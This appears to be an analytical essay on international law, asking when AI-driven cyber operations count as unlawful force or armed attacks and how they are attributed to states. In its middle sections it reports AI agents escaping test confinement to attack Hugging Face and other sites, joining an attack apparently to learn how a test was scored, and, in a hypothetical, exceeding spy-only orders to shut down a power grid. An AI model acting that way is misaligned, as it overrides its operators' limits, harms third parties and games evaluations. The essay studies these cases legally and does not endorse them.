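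Both sides of the debate over whether a use of force requires hostile intent rely on the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's intervention in Yugoslavia. The crew had an outdated map, and several Chinese nationals died. Those who say intent is required note that China complained of violations of its sovereignty and of diplomatic law but did not say that the United States had broken the ban on force. Buchan points out that China told the Security Council the bombing violated international law "[w]hether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq said it violated the Charter. He concludes that these governments held the United States responsible regardless of fault.

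His reading is plausible, but none of the three governments named Article 2(4), and he concedes that they might have been thinking of negligence. American officials had revised the map in 1997 and 1998 without noticing that the embassy had moved in 1996. Iran's argument was similarly ambiguous after an American warship shot down one of its airliners in 1988. It said that a mistake would not have made the shooting any less unlawful, but it also alleged gross negligence.

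States' recent statements about cyberspace are better evidence. Buchan found none that makes intention or negligence a condition of unlawful force, although the American statement of 2012 lists intent as one factor to consider. Australia and New Zealand refer to effects that are "intended or reasonably expected", a phrase that would make little sense if only intended effects counted. Buchan also argues that if intention were required, a state whose defensive software malfunctioned and attacked foreign networks would not have broken the ban on force, and victims would have to prove what a government intended.

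Nuno Marques, a doctoral researcher at Leeds Beckett University, reaches the same conclusion based on the opacity of machine learning. He argues that when nobody can reconstruct why a system acted, a test based on intention may depend on information that does not exist. But he cites the Nicaragua judgment as if it had ruled out intention, and the court did not go that far.

### How far responsibility extends

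A state that is responsible for unintended force is still not responsible for everything that follows from its acts. Buchan uses causation to set the limit. He starts with the "but for" test, under which a state caused the harm if it would not have happened without the state's conduct. A state that deploys an AI system will nearly always meet this test for harm the system does. The test fails when several causes would each have been enough, for example when two states independently disable the same network.

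Legal causation is the harder question, and states describe it differently. Norway looks at the "directness" of the link between operation and harm. This test is easy to apply but leaves out knock-on effects, which are often the worst part of a cyber operation. The United States asks whether the operation "proximately" results in the harm, which is a looser test, but the line between proximate and remote causes is unclear. Australia, New Zealand and the African Union ask whether the harm was expected or reasonably to be expected. Buchan prefers this standard and treats it as a test of whether a reasonable state in the same position would have foreseen the harm in the ordinary course of events.

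Under this standard, testing matters a great deal for AI. If a state releases software without being reasonably confident about what it will attack or where it will spread, Buchan would treat almost all the resulting harm as foreseeable. He applies the same reasoning when an outsider hacks or tricks the system, holding the state responsible if it should have known about the weakness, but not if the interference was unprecedented or highly sophisticated. Marques is stricter, because well-documented methods of manipulating AI systems are foreseeable.

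Buchan argues that this is not a negligence test, since a state that took every reasonable precaution is still responsible for harm it should have foreseen. His example is a worm that escapes from a sealed nuclear facility, as Stuxnet did. In practice the two tests are hard to distinguish, because most of his AI examples depend on how carefully the state trained and tested its system.

### From unlawful force to armed attack

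Even if all this is right, it shows only that a state has used force unlawfully. Most governments would also require the harm to be grave enough to count as an armed attack before the victim may respond with force, and the response must be necessary and proportionate. Extending the foreseeability test from uses of force to armed attacks is easy, since *Tallinn Manual 2.0* already applies it to both.

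Dropping the requirement of intention has more serious consequences for armed attacks than for other breaches of the ban on force. A state that breaks the ban by accident usually apologises and pays compensation, whereas a state that commits an armed attack may face military force in self-defence. A lawyer could therefore consistently accept Buchan's rule that a breach of the ban needs no intention and still require intention for an armed attack. The argument against requiring it is that people in a hospital without power need protection whether or not anyone meant to cut the power off, and their government will seldom know whether it was deliberate.

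The Tallinn majority's solution seems the best available. It leaves intention out of the definition of an armed attack but allows the victim to use force only when necessary. If the other state admits the mistake and stops its AI agent, force is no longer necessary.

### A blackout that nobody ordered

Suppose State A's intelligence service sends an AI agent to copy files from the company that runs State B's power grid and instructs it to change nothing. The agent had interfered with the controls six times in 400 trial runs on a simulated grid. On the real grid, it shuts down 12 of 80 substations. About 900,000 people lose power for ten hours, back-up generators fail at two hospitals, and 30 patients die.

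| View | Is it an armed attack on State B? |
| --- | --- |
| Johnston | Yes, if 30 deaths and the blackout are grave enough; the agent's autonomy and State A's intentions are irrelevant |
| Tallinn majority | Yes, if the harm is grave enough and was reasonably foreseeable |
| Tallinn minority | No, because State A meant only to spy |
| Hostile-intent authors | No, because on their view it is not even a use of force |
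| Buchan | He does not say; it is unlawful force if the harm was foreseeable, and State B must then show gravity |

Most governments would probably consider 30 deaths grave enough, since the court in *Oil Platforms* did not rule out that the mining of a single warship could justify self-defence. The choice of causal standard matters more. Under a strict test of directness, the shutdown counts but the deaths may not, because they happened only because the generators also failed. State B would then have to argue that ten hours without power was itself an armed attack, which few governments would accept. The American test would probably include the deaths, which followed within hours.

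Foreseeability involves predicting both the shutdown and its consequences. Any government can foresee that patients may die when hospitals lose power, but whether State A should have foreseen the shutdown is less clear. The agent failed in six of 400 trials, or 1.5 per cent, so a shutdown would not be the ordinary result of a mission. But if State A sent the same agent into 40 grids, the chance of at least one shutdown would be about 45 per cent, assuming the trials were realistic and the missions independent. A government might reasonably not expect a shutdown on any single mission and still have to expect one from the programme as a whole.

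Buchan considers almost exactly this case, in which software sent to copy data decides for itself to delete data or shut down networks. He would hold the state responsible if it lacked reasonable confidence in how the system would behave, because a reasonable state would have foreseen the "potential" for force. This is easier to establish than that the state should have foreseen harm in the ordinary course of events. With six failures on file, State A would be responsible under Buchan's test but might well not be under the stricter one.

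Buchan also thought that current technology was not yet so advanced. In mid-July 2026, two OpenAI models being tested left their confined environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The developers had not anticipated this, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had broken into three websites, also during testing.

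The legal scholar Ryan Calo, quoted by eNCA, expects future plaintiffs in American courts to find it easier to show that a developer should have foreseen such an attack, because there is now a precedent. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The reasoning transfers well to the law between states, where the test also depends on what a reasonable actor would have known at the time, although neither Calo's remark nor the lawsuit settles that law.

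After July 2026, a government can hardly claim to be surprised when an agent leaves its assigned task and breaks into systems that nobody told it to enter. The incident is weaker evidence that a grid shutdown was foreseeable. The agents at Hugging Face gained access without permission, but nobody reported that they had shut down physical infrastructure, and they were being tested for their hacking skills, not ordered to copy files quietly. State A's best defence would be a long record of realistic tests without any interference, but State B's right to defend itself would then depend on test results it has never seen. The Tallinn experts partly avoided this problem by asking whether the victim's own assessment was reasonable.

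### Many small attacks

AI also makes it easier to run many operations at once, so it matters more whether smaller incidents can together count as an armed attack, an idea known as the accumulation of events. The court has left this possibility open. In 1986 it asked whether the incursions amounted to an armed attack "singly or collectively", and in *Oil Platforms* it found that the incidents fell short "[e]ven taken cumulatively". It did not find an armed attack on a cumulative basis in either case.

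Adding up incidents helps a victim's case only if each incident did some harm of the relevant kind. Thirty data thefts still amount only to theft, so GTG-1002 would stay below the threshold however many organisations it stole from. Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, can shut hospitals and delay treatment, and a few hundred such incidents might together kill as many people as a missile strike.

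*The Accumulation of Events Doctrine in Contemporary Challenges* (Lubin and O. Y., 2026) argues that international law must adapt to AI-enabled ransomware to provide accountability for the cumulative injury such campaigns cause. That accountability is a matter of state responsibility, and arguing for it does not establish a right of self-defence. A state may owe compensation for a series of wrongs that, even taken together, never amounted to an armed attack.

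The victim would also have to trace the incidents to one attacker or a coordinated group, which AI may make harder. Anthropic found that GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools, so two unrelated groups using the same model and tools could leave very similar traces.

### Attacks at machine speed

Johnston accepts that AI, like any new weapons technology, requires lawyers to reconsider imminence. The standard most Tallinn experts preferred depends partly on when the victim would lose its last chance of an effective defence, and faster operations bring that moment forward. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the AI worked for one to four hours, and people took two to ten minutes to review its findings and approve the break-in. The Lieber Institute workshop warned that operations at such speed could overwhelm human operators and force them to rely on automated defences, with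 little or no time to check the likely effects.

However, the speed of an AI-enabled attack does not by itself justify striking earlier. The victim must still show that the other state is committed to an attack, and possessing a fast weapon is not evidence of that. If defensive software can shut the intruder out just as quickly, force is not necessary.

Autonomy also makes it harder to judge when an attack is imminent. The Tallinn experts did not regard malware that waits for a remote command as an imminent attack, since the intruder may never give the order. An AI agent inside a power grid may need no further order. If State A released it with instructions to cause a blackout, State A has already made its decision, and State B need not wait for the agent to act. If State A released it only to copy files, State A has not decided to attack, however dangerous the agent may be. State B can remove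 the agent from the grid and demand that State A recall it, but under the Tallinn standard State B may not bomb State A to prevent an accident.

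## Whose attack it is, and whether new law is needed

Even if the blackout in State B was grave enough to be an armed attack, State B must establish who ran the agent, whether the law treats that operator's conduct as a state's own, and whether force is a lawful reply before it strikes back. Investigators may identify the hackers and find no state behind them, and even if a state is responsible, the operation may not justify force.

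Lawyers use the Articles on State Responsibility to decide whether a cyber operation is attributable to a state. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed the Articles in 2001, and courts and governments widely treat them as a statement of customary law. Under the Articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Attribution alone therefore does not establish that the operation was unlawful, let alone that it was an armed attack.

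### Four operators of the same agent

If the agent behaves exactly as before but a military cyber command runs it, attribution is easy. Article 4 makes a state answerable for the acts of its organs, including its armed forces, intelligence services and cyber agencies. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and the international law of sovereignty and intervention*, points out that a military unit's operation is its state's act even if the unit could not have foreseen the results, though foreseeability may still determine whether the state broke the ban on force. Article 7 also makes a state answerable for officials acting in an official capacity when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, so State A would be answerable if an officer acting in that capacity released the agent without permission.

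Article 8 covers contractors and proxy groups if they act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. A contract to break into the grid would be enough. Attribution is harder when a government supports a group of hackers without dictating each operation. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the operation in question. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) notes that the court held that financing, organising and equipping a group, selecting its targets and planning its operations were not enough.

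In 1999 the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, "overall control", in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. Under this test, the state must support an armed group and help to organise or plan its activities, but need not order each act. The International Law Commission's commentary uses the stricter "effective control" test, and in 2007 the International Court of Justice rejected overall control as a test for state responsibility. Effective control is therefore the safer statement of the law, although it makes it easier for governments to avoid responsibility by keeping their instructions vague.

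AI makes it easier for a government to give a proxy group vague instructions, because the government could supply an agent with a broad aim and let the software choose targets and methods. If the group runs the agent itself, the government has done something close to supplying weapons, which the court did not regard as an armed attack. But if the government hosts the agent, sets its targets and can stop it, the government is running the operation and the group is little more than a front.

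Outsourcing also affects whether a state is responsible when its orders are disobeyed. The international lawyer Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, notes that Article 7 does not extend to groups covered only by Article 8. A government that hired a contractor to copy files might therefore escape responsibility if an employee of the contractor chose to cause a blackout. The government has a much weaker excuse if the contractor ran the AI agent exactly as ordered and the agent went further.

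A government is not responsible for what a private company does on its own. Several incidents similar to the Hugging Face break-in have since come to light. *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) mentions one in which an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorisation. The United States is not responsible for that hack merely because OpenAI is an American company. It would be responsible if it had directed the hack or, under Article 11, if it acknowledged the hack and adopted it as its own.

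A cyber operation by criminals is not attributed to a state just because its police leave them alone, since tolerating criminals is not the same as controlling them. The state may still have breached a separate duty not to let people use its territory to harm other states. That breach would entitle the victim state to take countermeasures, but the Articles on State Responsibility do not allow countermeasures to involve force.

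| Who runs the agent | Is it a state's act? | May the victim reply to an armed attack with force? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military cyber command | Yes | Yes, against that state, if force is necessary and proportionate |
| Contractor or proxy group | Yes, if the state instructed, directed or effectively controlled it | Yes, on the same conditions, if the operation is the state's act; otherwise disputed |
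| Company acting alone | No, unless a state adopts the conduct | Disputed, and seldom necessary if the authorities can stop the company |
| Criminal group | No, unless a state adopts the conduct | Disputed |

### The agent as a tool

All this assumes that the agent is a tool and that its acts are attributed to whoever deploys it. Most writers on the subject accept this. Schmitt reasons that autonomous systems are not independent actors in law, because people program them and decide to use them. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, write that such systems can increasingly "function as actors themselves", repeatedly finding weaknesses and carrying out attacks. This fairly describes what the software can do, but it does not make the software a legal person that can be held responsible.

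The legal scholar Bérénice Boutin objects that state responsibility depends on human conduct, and that when nobody can intervene after launch, the link between any human decision and the harm is too weak. She would still hold the state responsible by treating the system like a proxy under the state's direction or control, as in Article 8.

Gaeta finds Boutin's position inconsistent. When an operator has only a limited chance to override a system, Boutin traces the harm to the leaders who authorised its use. Leaders also authorise systems that nobody can override, so the same reasoning should apply to those systems. More fundamentally, Gaeta argues that attribution does not depend on physical causation. Roberto Ago, whose reports shaped the Articles, described attribution as a "normative" operation, because a state has no body of its own and the law has to specify whose conduct counts as the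 state's. If officials deploy an agent as part of their work, the state has acted, whether or not anyone chose the particular substation.

Gaeta was writing about weapons in war, but her argument rests on the general rules and seems right for cyber operations too. Boutin's solution would also be worse for victims, because it would replace the simple test for state organs with a demanding test of control, and an agent that ignored its instructions would fall outside Article 7.

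The tool analogy works less well when somebody else tampers with the tool. Ashley Deeks, an American international lawyer, imagines that State B poisons the data on which State A trains its armed underwater vehicles, possibly without State A's knowledge. After State A deploys them, the vehicles mistake State C's cruise ship for a warship and fire on it. Although nobody chose to attack the ship, Deeks thinks the case against State B is stronger if it could foresee the launch, and that State A may also be responsible if its testing or security was poor.

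### Attackers without a state

Article 51 does not specify who must commit the armed attack. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, the court described self-defence as a response to an attack by one state on another. Schmitt prefers the wider view that self-defence also covers attacks by private groups. Stroppa, in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, reports that most of the Tallinn Manual's experts agreed with him. Governments still disagree about whether it covers such attacks.

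Even on the wider view, the attackers are usually on the territory of a state that has not attacked anyone. The "unwilling or unable" doctrine would let the victim use force there without the host government's consent if that government will not or cannot stop the attackers. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, traces an early version to the 1837 British raid that prompted Webster's letter. Lord Ashburton, negotiating for Britain, complained that an American militia regiment had stood by while rebels fired from an American island.

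The doctrine has considerable support but falls well short of general agreement. Its main modern test was the campaign against Islamic State in Syria, where the United States, Britain, Germany, Canada and others relied on it to defend their operations. Belgium made a similar argument, noting that Syria did not control the territory from which the group operated. Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador and Cuba objected. Russia had invoked the doctrine in 2002 over Chechen fighters in Georgia, but in 2014 it insisted on either the host's consent or Security Council approval. A majority of the Tallinn experts supported the doctrine, but others disagreed.

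Terranova argues that AI would make the doctrine more dangerous for poor countries because armed groups may acquire capable systems long before the states they operate from acquire defences. Those states would then be "unable" almost by default. She would drop "unable" from the test and require the victim to offer help first. A host would then risk a strike only if it refused adequate help. But she would also let the victim act without approval if it decides that the help the host accepted was inadequate, which restores much of the test she wants to remove.

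In a cyber operation, a gang in one country may run its AI agent on rented servers in another. If the hosting company can close the gang's account within the hour, bombing the data centre is plainly unnecessary. If self-defence covers attacks by private actors, including unintended ones, a company's runaway agent could in principle commit an armed attack, but force would likewise rarely be justified while the developer was able and willing to shut the agent down.

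The plea of necessity is often more useful in these cases. As Schmitt explains, it does not require the victim to know who is behind an operation or to show that a state is responsible. A government may break into a foreign server to stop the agent if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger and does not seriously harm another state's essential interests. The government may not use force on this basis.

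### Proving who did it

International law has no agreed standard of proof for attributing an armed attack. Stroppa reports that France, Britain and the United States deny any duty to disclose the evidence behind an attribution, while the Netherlands regards the burden of proof for self-defence as "heavy". A government can therefore accuse another in public and keep its evidence secret. But it risks having to prove the accusation in court, as in *Oil Platforms*, where the International Court of Justice required the United States to prove that Iran had fired the missile at issue and found its evidence insufficient.

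Tracing an operation to a government computer is not enough to attribute it to that government, since someone else may have taken over the computer. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) separates evidence about whose system acted from evidence about who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. When American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya in 2020, they had several independent clues. The malware reused a password-stealing routine and file-wiping code from the same hackers' earlier operations, and its infrastructure overlapped with that of a 2016 intrusion at the World Anti-Doping Agency. But the public record still does not show who authorised the malware to spread beyond Ukraine.

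Clues like these lose value when many attackers use the same commercial models. Suppose investigators initially think there is a 50 per cent chance that State A was responsible. They then find a coding habit that appears in 90 per cent of State A's operations and 10 per cent of other attackers' operations, which raises the probability to 90 per cent. If the habit comes from a model that most attackers now use, and so appears in 80 per cent of other attackers' operations, finding it raises the probability only to about 53 per cent.

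Attribution is even harder when one person can control many agents. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents launched in January 2026, where about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million agent accounts. An investigator who sees ninety agents at work cannot assume that more than one person is behind them.

Commercial models can also provide new evidence. A company that runs a model for its customers may have records of their accounts and requests, which could show intention far better than code does. GTG-1002 used Anthropic's model, so Anthropic could describe how the group divided the work between people and software. But these records belong to a private company, usually one foreign to the victim, and an attacker who runs a model on its own computers leaves no such records with the developer.

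### Striking the wrong state

Suppose State B bombs a command centre in State A, then learns that a criminal gang had planted the evidence implicating State A. On a strict reading of Article 51, State B has broken the ban on force, because State A never attacked it. In *Oil Platforms*, the court called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective", which supports this reading. The Tallinn experts' standard of reasonableness would be more lenient towards State B.

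Deeks tentatively favours a similar standard, under which a state must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. She notes that after the United States shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, it suggested that it might not be legally responsible for a mistake of fact, and several governments, including Britain, France and Brazil, seemed to agree. Deeks acknowledges that this is thin evidence for a general rule.

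Her own concern is AI systems that start using force by mistake. In one of her examples, autonomous underwater vehicles misread the lawful passage of two foreign warships as an imminent attack and sink them. She would require the deploying state to show that it had used good data, tested the vehicles thoroughly and reviewed them as weapons. She would also expect the state to demand very high confidence in their performance, pay friendly hackers to attack them and test them against an opposing AI system. If governments think reasonableness does not require these additional checks, she proposes a stricter "abundance of caution" standard that would.

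The stricter standard also seems better for AI that attributes attacks. State B should have tested its system on falsified evidence before trusting it in a crisis. This testing would not slow State B's response to an attack much, because most of the work comes before deployment.

Neither standard fully protects State A, which may have lost soldiers to an excusable mistake. Schmitt, writing about sovereignty and intervention, thinks the state that makes a mistake should bear the consequences. Deeks notes that State B might owe compensation even if its mistake was reasonable, though lawyers dispute this. Compensation would be a sensible compromise, but State A might retaliate long before anyone discussed it, so State B would have to admit its error at once and probably share its forensic evidence. State B has no excuse if its mistake was about the law, for example if it treated a data theft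 as an armed attack.

Some governments may also want AI to judge whether a response is necessary and proportionate. In *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, Roscini (2026) accepts that AI could help by forecasting damage and identifying peaceful alternatives, but doubts that programmers can translate contested ideas such as reasonableness into code. This objection applies more to older, rule-based software than to current language models, which can discuss such ideas without anyone having coded them.

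Roscini's other objections are stronger. States have committed relatively few armed attacks since 1945, and in very different circumstances, so a system has little to learn from. Attackers can disguise where an operation came from, and unusual but harmless activity can look like preparation for an attack. If nobody can explain the system's reasoning, a government will struggle to meet the court's strict and objective test. Roscini says a system that reports a 90 per cent chance of attack should also give the grounds for that estimate. He also wants a human to be able to interrupt the response, for instance if peaceful means become available or the Security Council steps in.

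### Whether states need new rules

Schmitt, who represents the view that existing law is enough, concludes that autonomy creates "dilemmas of fact, not law", because it makes consequences harder to predict but does not change the rules. He is largely right about attribution to a state, and Gaeta's argument supports him. But his conclusion concerns sovereignty and intervention, not the use of force. His discussion of self-defence lists unsettled questions about the armed attack threshold, private attackers and mistakes of fact. A government can leave these questions open until a crisis if people decide how to respond, but it has to build an answer to each into a system before letting it respond automatically.

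Deeks argues for clearer state positions. If governments roughly agree in advance on who is responsible when an AI system goes wrong, she says, victims will react more predictably and accidents will be less likely to become wars. The strongest objection is that governments often benefit from ambiguity, as Terranova observes of the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, and may publish positions too vague to constrain them. Still, a government need not wait for a treaty to say what testing it expects of others and how it would report an accident.

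Nayak and colleagues want binding rules and have drafted model treaty language. Under their draft, a state that authorises an autonomous cyber system would be responsible for harm the system causes "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation", even if no human chose the target. The state could escape responsibility by showing that the system had scored high enough on a test of human control and had acted outside its programmed limits. The test measures how well the state can understand, predict, override and audit the system, and how much time it has to intervene. The test's weights and pass mark are illustrative.

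This draft would probably weaken the existing law. State A told its agent to change nothing on the grid, so the shutdown arguably fell outside the authorisation, in which case the new rule would not cover it. Under Article 4, as Gaeta and Schmitt read it, the shutdown is State A's act despite that instruction. The draft also does not help with evidence, since Nayak and colleagues leave the standard for attribution open. By contrast, Russia's treaty outline calls for accusers to substantiate their claims.

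Malik and colleagues propose an accountability rule that a country could adopt alone. Its government would have to notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for an offensive operation that might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would cover the intended targets and foreseeable side effects. They examined six national oversight bodies and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today.

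A secret notice to State A's parliament would create a dated record of who authorised the agent and what harm they expected, though it would not help State B identify its attacker. If State A later argued that nobody could have foreseen the blackout, that record would be the first evidence to request.
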